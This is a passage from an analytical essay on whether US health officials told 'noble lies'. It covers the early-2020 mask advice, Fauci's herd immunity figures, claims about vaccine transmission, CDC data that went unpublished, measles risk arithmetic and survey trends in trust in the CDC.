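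Opponents of the decision focus on young people. The American Cancer Society's advocacy arm, ACS CAN (2026), said it compromised the FDA's mission, and Colliver's *FDA Clears Zyn* (2026) reports that researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, called it a potent marketing tool. The evidence so far is fairly reassuring. Few young people use pouches, and in consumer studies the claim did not make young adults more inclined to try ZYN, HCPLive (2026) reported. But a study of a label cannot predict the effect of an advertising campaign, and the label is not the only promotion ZYN receives. CBS News' *As FDA approves new marketing for nicotine pouches, some doctors sound alarms* (2026) reports that the White House posted a TikTok video showcasing ZYN in late July. In August the FDA authorised 11 more ZYN pouches with 9 or 11 milligrams of nicotine, compared with 3 or 6 milligrams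 in the 20 that may carry the claim.

Some of the agency's own staff seem to have had little say. In May, new guidelines that opened the market to more unauthorised vapes and pouches surprised officials in its tobacco center (AP, *FDA staff blindsided by move allowing more e-cigarettes and nicotine pouches*, 2026). Smokers could reasonably wonder whether an accurate claim from the agency reflects science or politics.

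### Mistaken beliefs and trust

Smokers can hold false beliefs about relative risk because they trust official messages. A smoker who read "not a safe alternative" and concluded that pouches were as deadly as cigarettes had trusted the label, much as the students who came away thinking condoms were useless had trusted their teachers. Kozlowski predicted that people who discovered what officials had left out would doubt later official warnings, and critics of drug education share this fear. The surveys of harm beliefs cannot test this prediction because they do not measure trust.

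A few surveys have measured trust in relation to e-cigarettes. In a 2015 federal survey, people who had tried e-cigarettes trusted government agencies less for information about them than people who had not. Vapers may have lost trust because they caught officials exaggerating, or people who already distrusted the government may have been readier to try vaping. *It Is About Trust* (Alcalá and Shimoga, 2019) compared trust with use and perceived harm among 3,738 adults, but it was also a single survey and cannot show which came first. *Trends in Trust in the Sources of Health Information on E-Cigarettes* (2018) tracked trust in 13 sources over time, but only from 2015 to 2017, before the FDA's vaping campaign and the vaping-related lung injuries.

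Researchers have also asked whether people would now believe the comparison. In focus groups for *Smokers’ and Young Adult Non-Smokers’ Perceptions*, many doubted reduced-risk claims for snus and vapes. One smoker was "very skeptical about any claims", and others wanted statistics or already believed that vaping was about as bad as smoking. *Development and testing of relative risk-based health messages for electronic cigarette products*, a larger study, had people rate the believability of several such messages and of Europe's official warnings. Three of the messages, including "Use of this product is much less harmful than smoking", were rated about as believable as the warnings. So people may well accept the correction, though neither study told them that health agencies had known about the difference for years.

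## Masks in early 2020

Within five weeks in early 2020, American health officials went from telling the public not to buy face masks to asking everyone to wear one. The record only partly supports the many critics who call the first message a noble lie. A mask shortage shaped what officials told the public, but Fauci also seems to have believed that masks sold in shops did little to protect the people who wore them.

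### From "stop buying masks" to masks for everyone

Fauci, who directed the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, became less encouraging about masks during February. *As Trump criticizes, a look back at Fauci’s early coronavirus statements* (Greenberg, 2020) lists his remarks by date. On 31 January he told NBC that masks bought in shops don't keep the virus out and mostly help by stopping people touching their faces. On 2 February he told CNN that a mask "may be better than no mask". By 19 February he was telling USA Today that there was "absolutely no reason whatsoever" to wear one in the United States, which then had about 15 known cases.

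On 27 February the CDC advised on Facebook that only health workers, people with Covid and those caring for them needed masks. Two days later the Surgeon General, Jerome Adams, tweeted "STOP BUYING MASKS!" According to 10News, he wrote that masks were "NOT effective in preventing general public from catching #Coronavirus", but that if health workers couldn't get them, everyone would be at risk.

Fauci repeated the advice on the CBS programme *60 Minutes* on 8 March. He said there was "no reason to be walking around with a mask", and that a mask might block a droplet but did not give the "perfect protection" people imagined. FactCheck.org's *Outdated Fauci Video on Face Masks Shared Out of Context* quotes the rest of the exchange, in which Fauci said masks were important for infected people and that he had nothing against others wearing them. When the interviewer asked whether this could lead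 to a shortage, he replied, "Exactly, that's the point."

The WHO gave much the same advice and kept to it after declaring a pandemic in March. It did not encourage the general public to cover their faces until June, according to *Unmasking the Ethics of Public Health Messaging in a Pandemic* (Ho and Huang, 2021).

The CDC changed its position sooner. On 3 April it recommended cloth face coverings in shops and other public places where people could not easily keep their distance. It cited new studies showing that people without symptoms could pass on the virus. President Trump said he would not wear one himself.

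In June, Fauci told TheStreet, a financial news site, that "masks work", and that health officials had held off recommending them because they were "in very short supply" (The Hill's *Fauci*). On 1 July, in NPR's *Fauci* (2020), Mary Louise Kelly asked why officials had not simply told Americans there weren't enough masks. Fauci answered that there had been confusion about what it means for a mask to work. He conceded that the mixed message, though "well meant to allow masks to be available for health workers", was now "detrimental" to getting people to wear them. Two weeks later, in CBS News' *Fauci says he doesn't like "to be pitted against the president"*, he said he had no regrets, because his advice had been correct in the context of the time.

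### The shortage and Fauci's private advice

Masks really were in short supply. On the day of the *60 Minutes* interview, CBS News' *March 2020* (2020) reported that prices were surging and that the country's largest maker of surgical masks was struggling to meet demand. By early April the federal emergency stockpile had run out. In Nieman Reports' *You’ve Got to Evolve with the Science. Science Is a Self‑Correcting Process* (2021), Fauci said that people in the White House Situation Room had warned against sending the public out to buy masks. After his interview with TheStreet, Mediaite presented his explanation as a confession in an article headlined *Dr. Fauci Admits Feds Initially Misled About Face Masks*.

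But the February message was a lie only if Fauci believed at the time that masks would protect ordinary people. The best evidence of what he believed is an email he sent on 5 February to Sylvia Burwell, a former health secretary, which journalists obtained in 2021 through a freedom of information request. Science Feedback's *Fauci’s emails don’t support viral claims on masks, hydroxychloroquine and virus engineering* quotes him telling her that masks were really for infected people, that a typical drugstore mask was "not really effective in keeping out virus", and that it might provide a slight benefit against droplets if someone coughed on her. He had told NBC much the same five days earlier. Misleading one former official would have saved almost no masks, so he presumably meant it.

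The email is weaker evidence about March and no evidence about Adams. It also differs a little from the public message, since it mentions a "slight benefit" from masks, while Adams's tweet called them "NOT effective". The tweet reached far more people than Fauci's milder remark to CNN.

By 27 March Fauci was publicly acknowledging that the advice against masks was really about who should get them first. In a question-and-answer session with the basketball player Stephen Curry, he explained that when officials told people they didn't need a mask, "what we're really saying is make sure you prioritize it". He added that with unlimited supplies, people could get "some degree of protection". The CDC continued to advise healthy people against masks for another week.

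Adams and Fauci were both open about the shortage. Adams mentioned health workers' needs in the same tweet, and Fauci agreed on *60 Minutes* that a shortage was the point. Anyone who heard their full statements could work out the motive, but not how much of the claim that masks didn't help came from evidence and how much from the shortage. If this was a noble lie, it was told mainly for the good of health workers, and only indirectly for the people who heard it.

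### Spread without symptoms

Officials' preferred explanation is that the science changed. Masks catch droplets from an infected person's mouth and nose, so it is enough for people who are coughing to wear them, unless people who feel well also spread the virus. In that case everyone has to wear one, because nobody knows who is infectious.

In January 2020 Fauci thought it far likelier that people with symptoms would drive the spread of the virus. He told a White House briefing on the 28th that in the history of respiratory viruses, people without symptoms had "never been the driver of outbreaks". By 2021 he was saying that they accounted for at least half of transmission. This change in understanding also makes the earlier and later advice on masks compatible, because Adams had written that masks would not stop people catching the virus, and the CDC recommended them in April mainly to stop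 people spreading it.

Evidence that people without symptoms could spread the virus emerged gradually. Dean Winslow, an infectious disease physician at Stanford, told FactCheck.org that such spread "was just not known" in early March. But Fauci had said on 21 January that people often shed viruses like this for a day or so before feeling ill, and that nobody had yet established whether they did with this one. A week later the CDC said it had heard reports of such cases but had not seen the data. Ho and Huang cite several studies that pointed to spread without symptoms while officials were still advising against masks. In February officials could truthfully have told the public that they did not know whether healthy-looking people spread the virus, and that the advice would change if they did.

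Fauci gave Nieman Reports two more reasons. One was the incorrect claim that the only data on masks came from hospitals. A review published in April 2020, which Science Feedback describes, covered 19 randomised trials of masks against respiratory viruses. Eight of them took place in the community and must have started before the pandemic. The reviewers concluded that masks appeared to be effective in that setting, with or without hand washing.

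His other reason is that it became clear that cloth masks worked and that there was "really no shortage of masks at all". Hospitals were in fact short of surgical masks and N95s, the close-fitting masks that filter fine particles, but the public could wear home-made cloth masks without competing for them. Officials could therefore recommend cloth masks while protecting hospital supplies, which makes it hard to tell how much of the change in advice came from new evidence and how much from having a way around the shortage.

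### Weak evidence and firm words

Officials may also have read thin evidence honestly but reported it too firmly. Adams told people that masks don't work, when a careful official could have said that there was little evidence they protect the wearer. One abstinence curriculum had overstated the research on condoms in the same way.

Mask evidence is thin partly because it is hard to collect. Ho and Huang point out that researchers could not ethically expose people without masks to the coronavirus for comparison, and that in studies of whole populations it is hard to separate the effect of masks from the effects of ventilation, crowding and distancing. Most of the encouraging Covid studies came out after the CDC's reversal, and most were observational. In one, researchers in Beijing studied 124 families with a confirmed case and found that masks were 79% effective at reducing spread within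 the family if people wore them before the first patient fell ill. But families who wear masks at home before anyone has symptoms are probably careful in other ways too.

Fauci's language supports this reading. On *60 Minutes* in March, he argued against masks because their protection was not perfect. In July he argued for them, telling NPR that partial protection "isn't 100% protection by any means" but was enough to make masks worth wearing. Few health measures give perfect protection, and officials don't usually advise against hand washing for that reason. *Video shows Fauci reflecting on early recommendations to not wear masks* (O'Rourke, 2022) reports that when an ABC interviewer reminded him in October 2022 that he had been "very definitive", Fauci said he would have "analyzed it a little bit better".

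The evidence suggests that Fauci sincerely doubted that masks would do much for healthy people, and that the shortage gave him and others a reason to present that doubt as fact. This was exaggeration, partly for strategic reasons. The strongest case for a noble lie is late March, when Fauci thought masks would give the public some protection but the official advice still implied that they would not. There is too little evidence to judge Adams's case.

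The mask debate has since become partisan. The Republican-led Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Pandemic's *After Action Review of the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2024) attributes mistrust of public health bodies to officials' "flip flopping" on masks. It also concludes that masks were ineffective at controlling the spread of Covid, which would mean that the February advice was roughly right and the April advice was mistaken. Democrats on the committee published their own report, and the two sides disagreed about how well masks worked (Scripps News' *House Republicans' COVID-19 report points finger at Wuhan lab, Fauci*).

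### Why nurses needed masks more than shoppers

The two claims in Adams's tweet, that masks would not protect the public and that health workers could not do without them, can both be nearly true, though many people found the combination absurd. A nurse spends whole shifts close to infected patients, and a shopper in February 2020 was unlikely to meet one. Suppose a mask halves the wearer's risk of infection, and that over a month a nurse without one has a 10% chance of catching the virus and a shopper has a 0.1% chance. Masks for 100 nurses would prevent five infections. Masks for 100 shoppers would prevent 0.05, or one for every 2,000 shoppers. The nurses' masks would prevent a hundred times as many infections, even though masks work equally well for both groups.

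An official who reasoned like this could ask people to leave masks for hospitals without claiming that masks were useless. Instead, officials added warnings that people would wear masks badly, touch their faces, or feel so safe that they stopped keeping their distance. Ho and Huang note that there was no clear evidence for these worries. The last worry is another appeal to risk compensation, which reviews had not found with cycle helmets or HPV vaccination.

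Zeynep Tufekci, who studies technology and society at the University of North Carolina, proposed a different message in the *New York Times* on 17 March, more than two weeks before the CDC's reversal. She wanted officials to admit the "full painful truth" and ask people who had stocked up on masks to give some to nearby doctors and nurses, according to *Zeynep Tufekci* from the UNC School of Information and Library Science. She argued that the contradictory messages had made people distrust the authorities and might have fuelled the hoarding.

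A post on the forum LessWrong, *Why Telling People They Don't Need Masks Backfired*, calls this argument plausible but notes that the column offers no evidence that trust had suffered. Tufekci's alternative is also untested. Had officials said that masks help a little, some people would have bought more of them, and hospitals might have had fewer as a result. But demand was surging a week after Adams told people to stop buying, so the official message was not protecting supplies very well.

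Asking people to make their own masks would have avoided much of this problem. Officials had little evidence about cloth masks in February, but being wrong would have done little harm. Ho and Huang argue that tentative evidence is enough to justify a minor inconvenience in an emergency, provided officials explain that the advice is provisional. They cite a modelled estimate that requiring masks for employees of public-facing businesses from 14 March could have cut the growth rate of American cases and deaths by about 10% within six weeks. That estimate depends heavily on assumptions about how well masks work, which is disputed.

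### Early mask use in East Asia

Ho and Huang report that officials in most Western countries, including Canada and Italy, also discouraged people without symptoms from wearing masks in the first three months. Hong Kong, Taiwan and South Korea had learned from SARS in 2003 and, in South Korea's case, MERS in 2015. People there began wearing masks soon after the first Chinese cases, either because officials encouraged it or on their own initiative. The psychologist Duckworth writes in *There Are 3 Things We Have to Do* that close to 99% of Hong Kong residents had worn masks since early February. In mid-April, after the CDC's reversal, only a third of Americans told Gallup they always wore one outside the home.

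Duckworth also contrasts Hong Kong's four deaths with more than 20,000 in New York City, but she accepts that masks were not the only difference. Hong Kong is more useful as evidence that people with little trust in their leaders can still adopt a health measure. Its government was deeply unpopular after a year of protests, yet people there wore masks almost universally. Tufekci credits the city's residents, who remembered SARS, with "in effect saving themselves" (UNC School of Information and Library Science's *Zeynep Tufekci advocates mask wearing in open letter to U.S. Governors*).

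### Reactions on Facebook and Twitter

Two studies looked at how Americans reacted online to the CDC's reversal. Laurent-Simpson (2023), in *COVID-19 and Masking Disparities*, read the agency's Facebook announcement of 3 April and the 1,041 posts others made under it through 7 April. She sorted those posts by theme, and a post could fall under more than one.

| What the posts expressed | Posts | Share |
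|---|---|---|
| Cloth masks help protect other people | 224 | 21% |
| Cloth masks do not protect the wearer | 124 | 12% |
| The CDC has contradicted itself | 74 | 7% |
| The CDC is lying | 72 | 7% |
| The CDC took too long to recommend masks | 55 | 5% |
| Asian countries were a better guide | 51 | 5% |

Much of the distrust came from people who favoured masks, although Laurent-Simpson had expected it to come from opponents. Some had ignored the February advice and felt the reversal proved them right. Others had followed it and felt betrayed, including one who would "happily" have started sewing masks in January if the CDC had been more honest. People who thought cloth masks were useless also lost faith in the agency, because they had agreed with its first message and not its second. Laurent-Simpson concludes that the CDC would have been blamed whatever it did.

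The study shows what people complained about, but not how common those complaints were among the public. People who comment on a government agency's page are often there to complain, and a few users wrote many of the posts. The study has no comparable set of comments from before the reversal, so it can't show how many of these people already distrusted the CDC in January. Even in this sample, the three themes it links most closely to distrust (useless cloth masks, contradiction and delay) cover at most 253 posts, about a quarter of the total.

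The Twitter study is much larger. Ramjee, Pollack and colleagues (2023), in *Evolving Face Mask Guidance During a Pandemic*, collected about 1.1 million American tweets that mentioned masks between March and June 2020, and the same number of other tweets about Covid. One program rated each tweet as positive, negative or neutral. Another counted words that a standard dictionary links to emotions such as trust or fear. The researchers compared the trends before and after 3 April.

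One study of tweets reports that trust words in mask tweets were increasing by about 0.004 a day on its scale before the 3 April announcement, and that trust fell afterwards, with a coefficient of −0.004. If the second figure is the change in the trend, as is common in this kind of model, trust words only stopped increasing. If it is the new trend, they declined about as fast as they had risen. Negative mask tweets became more common after the announcement, but over the whole period they were no more common than negative tweets about other Covid topics. Mask tweets also contained more trust words than tweets about those other topics.

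Trust words in mask tweets declined again when the advice went the other way, after the CDC told vaccinated people on 13 May 2021 that they could stop wearing masks. People may have been reacting to the change in advice rather than to masks, much as readers in the dietary experiments reacted badly to articles that challenged familiar advice.

Counting words is a crude way to measure trust in the CDC. A tweet that says "I don't trust the CDC" contains a trust word, and a tweet about trusting a home-made mask may not mention the agency at all. Twitter users are younger, richer and better educated than other Americans. The study also has no comparison group of people who didn't hear about the reversal, and many other things could have changed the tone of the conversation in the spring of 2020, including lockdowns and the president's refusal to wear a mask.

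Opponents of masks used the earlier advice. By May, Facebook pages were sharing the *60 Minutes* clip without its date, as though Fauci still opposed masks. In July, Trump told an interviewer that Fauci "said don't wear masks and now he says wear them". When NPR's Kelly asked whether officials had lost trust and whether this explained some of the hostility to masks, Fauci, speaking from impression rather than data, said he thought the reversal "did have an effect" but that many other things also influenced whether people wore them.

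Most Americans still complied. In surveys that Laurent-Simpson cites, 62% were wearing masks within days of the new advice and 76% a month later. Nobody knows how many more would have worn them if officials had said in February that masks might help a little and that hospitals needed them first.

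## Covid vaccines and herd immunity, 2020 to 2022

The United States began vaccinating people against Covid in December 2020, and officials needed most of the country to agree to be vaccinated. Over the next 14 months, they made several statements that were more encouraging or less complete than the evidence behind them. The motive is fairly clear in one case, because Fauci described it to a newspaper.

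### Fauci's herd immunity threshold

Herd immunity is reached when so many people are immune that each infected person infects fewer than one other on average, and the outbreak shrinks. The share who must be immune is 1 − 1/R0, where R0 is the average number of people each infected person would infect if nobody were immune. That share is 67% if R0 is 3, 75% if it is 4, 80% if it is 5 and 83% if it is 6.

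Early data from China and Italy put R0 at about 3, so most experts, including Fauci, said that herd immunity would require 60 to 70% of people to be immune. In late 2020 he began saying 70 to 75%, and in mid-December he told CNBC "75, 80, 85 per cent". The next day he told the New York Times, in an interview reprinted in Deccan Herald's *How much herd immunity is enough*, that he had been raising the figure deliberately, partly because of new science and partly because he felt the country was ready to hear what he really thought. He had said 70 to 75% when polls found that only about half of Americans would take a vaccine, then thought "I can nudge this up a bit" and went to 80 or 85% when newer polls found 60% or more. He believed the real range was 70 to 90%, but would not say 90 because it might discourage people.

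Fauci's figures were all defensible at the time. Epidemiologists told the New York Times that a threshold of 60 to 70% was almost certainly too low, because Chinese scientists had undercounted the first wave and because "superspreader" events could push R0 to 4, 5 or 6. Marc Lipsitch of Harvard agreed that the threshold could be 85% or higher, but called this a "guesstimate". The CDC gave no figure, saying that experts did not know the threshold.

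Fauci's herd immunity estimate had also risen before the interview. Earlier in December, he had given 75 to 80% at a Harvard event (Harvard Gazette's *Fauci says herd immunity possible by fall, 'normality' by end of 2021*, 2020). A few days after the interview appeared, he denied changing the target on purpose and said the numbers had been "guestimates" (KTVU's *Fauci claims herd immunity numbers were 'guestimates,' settles on 75-80%*).

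This was strategic shading, and by Fauci's first account it came close to a noble lie. Listeners who heard "70 to 75%" in November would have taken it for his best estimate, but it was the bottom of the range he believed, and he chose it partly because of the polls. It is unclear what this achieved. Nobody has shown that a higher figure would have discouraged people from getting vaccinated, and people can learn little from the threshold about whether a vaccine is good for *them*. In CIDRAP's *8 things US pandemic communicators still get wrong*, Sandman argues that the public can tolerate uncertainty if officials state it confidently and matter-of-factly. Fauci could have said from the start what he eventually told the newspaper, that the threshold was "somewhere between 70 and 90%, and nobody knows".

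All these thresholds refer to immune people, and a vaccinated person counts in full only if the vaccine stops them catching the virus and passing it on. If R0 is 5 and a vaccine cuts transmission by 90%, then 0.80 ÷ 0.90, or 89% of the population, must take it to reach herd immunity. If it cuts transmission by only 70%, vaccinating everyone would not be enough. In December 2020 nobody knew how much the vaccines cut transmission. The 95% effectiveness found in the Pfizer trial was against illness with symptoms, as the biologist Joshua Weitz points out in a dialogue with his colleague Greg Gibson (Weitz, in *Revisionism in the Wake of Covid*).

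### Whether vaccinated people could carry the virus

On 29 March 2021 Rochelle Walensky, the new director of the CDC, told MSNBC that her agency's data suggested "vaccinated people do not carry the virus, don't get sick". *Can vaccinated people spread the virus* (2021) reports that she was referring to a CDC study in which one dose of the Pfizer or Moderna vaccine was 80% effective at preventing infection and two doses were 90%. If 100 people would have caught the virus without the vaccine, about ten would still catch it after two doses.

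Other scientists objected at once. Paul Duprex, who directs the University of Pittsburgh's vaccine research centre, said infection was much harder after vaccination, "but don't think for one second" that it was impossible. Within days a CDC spokesperson said Walensky had spoken "broadly" and that the evidence wasn't clear on whether vaccinated people could spread the virus (Washington Examiner, *CDC walks back director's claim that vaccinated people don't carry COVID-19*, 2021). In May, after the CDC told vaccinated people they could mostly stop wearing masks, Walensky again spoke more loosely than her agency, KION reported.

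Walensky exaggerated a good result. The study made it reasonable to think that vaccinated people would seldom pass on the virus, and she could accurately have said they were "much less likely to." Her agency quickly corrected her, which suggests enthusiasm more than a plan to mislead, but far more people probably heard the interview than the correction. The findings also did not hold up well. By late summer the CDC had reported on an outbreak in Provincetown, Massachusetts, in which vaccinated people caught the virus and spread it.

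The exaggeration about transmission mattered more than Fauci's percentages because it bore on whether governments should require vaccination. In an interview with two critics of the pandemic response, the political scientist Yascha Mounk argues that the case for compulsion is much stronger if your vaccination protects me than if it mainly protects you (*Frances Lee & Stephen Macedo on Why Institutions Failed During COVID*). The Biden administration went ahead with its mandates after the Provincetown report. Sandman (2022) writes in *Public Health Tells Noble Lies* that in December 2021 it was a reasonable guess that unvaccinated people spread the Omicron variant more than vaccinated people did, but that officials routinely stated this despite scanty data.

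### Credit for having had Covid

Officials readily praised the protection vaccines gave but were slow to acknowledge the protection from infection. Stephen Macedo, one of Mounk's guests, says that a few months after its "no evidence" announcement about immunity, the WHO changed the definition of herd immunity on its website to count only vaccination, then changed it back when people complained.

The evidence at the time justified caution but not the new definition. Epidemiologists had long accepted that infection contributes to herd immunity, but Gibson recalls that by late summer 2020 scientists knew people could catch this virus twice within a few months. Macedo thinks the WHO wanted people to avoid infection and wait for a vaccine, and he calls that goal "arguably absolutely the right thing to do". He objects only to misleading people to achieve it.

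By March 2022 much more was known about how immunity from infection compared with immunity from vaccination. Sandman described the studies as "all over the map", but judged that a past infection was at least as good as one dose of an mRNA vaccine (the Pfizer and Moderna type) and perhaps as good as two. He wrote that American officials still gave no credit for past infection because they wanted everyone fully vaccinated, though he infers this motive and does not document it. There were also defensible reasons for the policy. A vaccination record is easier to check than a past infection, as Macedo acknowledges, and a rule that rewards infection might tempt some people to seek it. If officials held these views, they could have explained them and still told recovered people roughly how well protected they were.

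### Data the CDC kept back

On 20 February 2022 the New York Times reported that the CDC had not published large portions of the Covid data it collected. Sandman quotes the reporter, Apoorva Mandavilli, who wrote that one of the most glaring omissions was data on how well vaccines and boosters worked, particularly in younger adults. She wrote that a recurring reason for not publishing data was "fear that the information might be misinterpreted".

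Officials had some reason to fear that people would misread hospital totals. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 people are vaccinated, that an unvaccinated person has a 10% chance of ending up in hospital, and that the vaccine cuts this chance by 80%. Ten unvaccinated people and 18 vaccinated people will go to hospital. Anyone who saw only those totals could conclude that the vaccine was harmful, when it had prevented 72 hospital stays. The remedy is to publish the rates, 10% and 2%, with the totals. A healthy 25-year-old deciding whether to have a booster had good reason to want the figures for that age group, so officials could not harmlessly leave them out.

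Sandman says officials were candid about the rare blood clots that followed the Johnson & Johnson vaccine and the heart problems that followed the mRNA vaccines, and notes that they paused vaccination to investigate. He thinks the pauses probably increased hesitancy more than they built credibility. He also says officials' acknowledgments became perfunctory once they decided everyone should still be vaccinated. Macedo is more critical, saying there was "not full transparency" about side effects.

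### A survey of hesitant Germans

Between December 2022 and February 2023, Wegwarth, Hertwig and colleagues surveyed 763 adults in Germany who were hesitant about Covid vaccines (*The impact of nontransparent health communication during the COVID-19 pandemic*, 2024). About a third said that what politicians and scientists told them had made them more sceptical of vaccines in general, three times as many as said it had made them more open.

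| | More sceptical | No change | More open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 265 (34.7%) | 408 (53.5%) | 90 (11.8%) |
| Found the communication incomprehensible | 91% | 77% | 26% |
| Thought information was missing | 61% | 36% | 37% |

When respondents who found the communication incomprehensible chose their main reason from a list, 37% of the more sceptical chose the gap between official claims and later events, and 35% chose the gap between the advertised "90% effectiveness" and the number of vaccinated people they saw getting infected. Respondents who thought information was missing wanted detailed figures on side effects most often.

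These answers fit the idea that overselling the vaccine backfired, but they are weak evidence for it. Everyone in the sample was already hesitant, and the researchers relied on people's own accounts of why their attitudes had changed. Someone who turned against vaccines for political reasons might easily blame the government's messages. The researchers also wrote the list of complaints, based on what they considered failures of transparency. The survey can't show how many people would have become sceptical if the messages had been clearer.

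One part of the survey complicates the case for candour. Asked which of four vaccine messages was most trustworthy, 28% of people chose the one that gave benefits and harms as absolute risks, and about as many, 29%, chose the one that gave only "90% effectiveness". The fewest, 19%, chose the message that Wegwarth and colleagues call deceptive, which paired a relative benefit with absolute harms. The researchers suggest that people may have trusted the 90% message because it was familiar. Randomised experiments are a better test of whether candour increases trust.

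### *In Covid's Wake* and its critics

Macedo and Frances Lee, his fellow guest on Mounk's podcast, are political scientists at Princeton. Their book *In Covid's Wake* (2025) has a chapter headed "Noble lies?", and the question mark seems to reflect a difference between them. Macedo accepts the phrase for the messages about natural immunity, and uses "noble obfuscation" for cases where officials hide part of the truth without lying. Lee doubts that "noble lie" fits the mask advice, which she thinks matched the conventional wisdom before the pandemic. She also doesn't think leaders intended to deceive people with the claim that a vaccinated person becomes "a dead end to the virus", but she calls it reckless to promise that on so little evidence.

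More broadly, they argue that health officials see their job partly as "messaging and trying to nudge people's behavior", as Macedo said in a talk reported in Harvard Gazette's *What we still need to learn from pandemic* (2025). They also say that experts labelled as misinformation some claims that were true or at least arguable, such as the claim that recovery from infection adds to a population's immunity. Neither is a vaccine sceptic. They found that by January 2023 death rates were nearly 30% higher in Republican-led states than in Democratic-led ones, and that the whole gap opened after vaccines became available.

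Much of the criticism of the book concerns its other main argument, that lockdowns and school closures saved few lives. Weitz replies that these measures bought time until vaccines arrived, and that the vaccines then saved more than a million American lives. Those arguments could be right even if officials were dishonest. In the same dialogue, Gibson, who also defends the public health response, says that people "were sold on the idea" that the vaccines would prevent infection.

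At Macedo's Harvard talk, an audience member compared a pandemic to a war, in which governments keep secrets to protect the public. Macedo argued that in Vietnam, officials misled themselves as well as the public about the costs and the chances of success. The war comparison is imperfect because wartime secrecy usually keeps information from an enemy, whereas publishing the CDC's data would have informed the people the agency was meant to protect.

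Others object that Macedo and Lee's book judges only one side. The public health lawyer Wendy Parmet, in *Reflections and Revisionism*, concedes that Fauci and the Surgeon General made clear errors on masks. But she argues that the book ignores how conservative politicians and broadcasters spread misinformation, which changed the choices open to health officials. The Bulwark's *The COVID-19 Revisionists Are Twisting the Record* points to a double standard, in which people who promoted junk remedies or predicted a few thousand deaths have never apologised. This is a fair complaint about the public argument, and it may explain why officials felt they had to simplify, but 70 to 75% still wasn't Fauci's real estimate.

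Balkinization's *Macedo and Lee's "In Covid's Wake" (long post)* (2025) takes a reasonable middle position. It finds the book's criticism of overconfident experts strong, but its criticism of the politicians who had to make decisions much weaker, since governments rarely weigh costs carefully in a crisis.

### Sandman's measles arithmetic

Sandman's clearest example of a truth that officials leave unsaid is about measles. He argues that for an individual American child in a well-vaccinated community, the measles vaccine is now more dangerous than going without it. He says almost nobody in medicine would explain this to a hesitant parent, and that a doctor friend told him doing so would be malpractice.

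His calculation compares pneumonia after measles with anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction, after the MMR vaccine. From 2010 to 2020, the country averaged fewer than 300 measles cases a year, and about 1 in 20 children with measles gets pneumonia, which gives about 15 cases of pneumonia a year. Children receive nearly 10 million doses of MMR a year, and about 1 dose in 200,000 causes anaphylaxis, which gives about 50 cases a year.

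The inputs are mostly sound. The CDC's annual counts for those years average just under 300, but they range from 13 in 2020 to 1,274 in 2019. Ten million doses looks high, since two doses for each of the roughly 4 million children born in a year would be 8 million. By his own figures, the two harms are equal at 1,000 measles cases a year, so his conclusion already failed in 2019, when there would have been about 64 cases of pneumonia. The CDC counted more than 2,200 measles cases in 2025, which implies at least 110 cases of pneumonia, and the 2026 count passed 1,000 within the first few months.

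A more serious problem is that Sandman compares totals, but a parent needs to know the risk to one child. The 50 allergic reactions are spread over millions of vaccinated children, while most of the pneumonia occurs among the few who are unvaccinated. Suppose 1 in 20 of the 4 million children born each year, or 200,000, never gets the vaccine, and all measles cases occur among unvaccinated children. If the annual number of cases stays the same, the 200,000 unvaccinated children from each birth year will eventually have as many cases as the whole country has in one year. A child who gets two doses has a 1 in 100,000 chance of anaphylaxis.

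| Measles cases a year | Cases of pneumonia | An unvaccinated child's chance of pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 2 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 300 (2010–2020 average) | 15 | 1 in 13,000 |
| 1,274 (2019) | 64 | 1 in 3,100 |
| 2,200 (roughly 2025) | 110 | 1 in 1,800 |
| 3.5 million (before the vaccine) | 175,000 | 1 in 23 |

Even in Sandman's own decade, the average unvaccinated child was over seven times more likely to get pneumonia from measles than a vaccinated child was to have anaphylaxis. Some measles patients are adults or babies too young for the vaccine, and excluding them would lower the estimate of the unvaccinated child's risk, but probably not sevenfold. Doctors can also usually treat anaphylaxis on the spot.

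His claim can still hold for some children. Measles outbreaks cluster where many people are unvaccinated, so an unvaccinated child in a town where nearly everyone else has had the vaccine may face far less than the average risk, but only because the neighbours are vaccinated. In crowded places measles can keep spreading until more than 95% of people are immune, so a few families reasoning the same way can bring the risk back. A doctor could truthfully tell a parent that the vaccine's risk is about 1 in 100,000, and that the risk of going without it is usually several times higher and depends on what other parents decide.

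## Trust in American health agencies, 2019 to 2026

Trust in the CDC has fallen sharply twice since the pandemic began, by about 16 points in mid-2020 and by as much as 27 points between spring 2025 and spring 2026. Most surveys show it holding fairly steady in between, even though critics exposed the exaggerations and omissions about vaccines during those years. The case that noble lies reduced trust therefore rests mainly on the summer of 2020, and the mask reversal was only one of many things that happened then.

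### Comparing surveys

In March 2025, 77% of Americans said they trusted the CDC's health recommendations, according to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health and the de Beaumont Foundation's *A View from 100 Days* (2025). That same month, Axios (2025) put trust in the agency at 62%. Opinion can't have moved 15 points that quickly, so most of the gap must come from how the pollsters asked. Polls reliably show a change in trust only when the same pollster repeats the same question.

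Trust figures also depend on which answers a pollster counts. In February 2022, CBS News reported that 37% of adults trusted the CDC's recommendations "a great deal" and another 37% trusted them "somewhat", so trust could be reported as either 37% or 74%. A year earlier, MPR News' *Poll finds public health has a trust problem* had reported that only 52% had a great deal of trust in the agency. Comparing that 52% with the 77% of 2025 would give the false impression that trust had risen sharply.

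In April 2020, 68% of Americans had high trust in information from the CDC, according to Associated Press' *AP-NORC poll* (2020). In October, 36% had high trust in "federal health officials at agencies like" the CDC and the FDA (MPR News' *AP-NORC/USAFacts poll* (2020)). Trust may well have fallen over those months, but comparing the two figures can mislead because the first question was about the CDC's information and the second was about federal health officials.

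There is no good baseline from 2019. A Harvard poll that summer asked 1,550 adults about their trust in "public health agencies" in general, and only on the safety of childhood vaccines; 37% trusted them "a great deal" (Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, *Poll finds public support for school-based vaccination*, 2019). Harvard's question about the CDC's advice goes back only to February 2022. The earliest usable figures for the CDC come from March 2020, when trust may have been unusually high because people often rally behind institutions at the start of a crisis.

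The best series of repeated survey questions come from Harvard, the health research organisation KFF, and a panel described in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Annenberg Science and Public Health Knowledge Monitor*. All the figures below combine the top two answer choices.

| Question | Share who trust the CDC or are confident in it |
|---|---|
| KFF: reliable information on coronavirus | 85% (March 2020), 83% (late March 2020), 67% (early September 2020) |
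| Annenberg: trustworthy information on preventing and treating Covid | 75% (April 2021), 77% (November 2021), 72% (January 2022), 74% (January 2023) |
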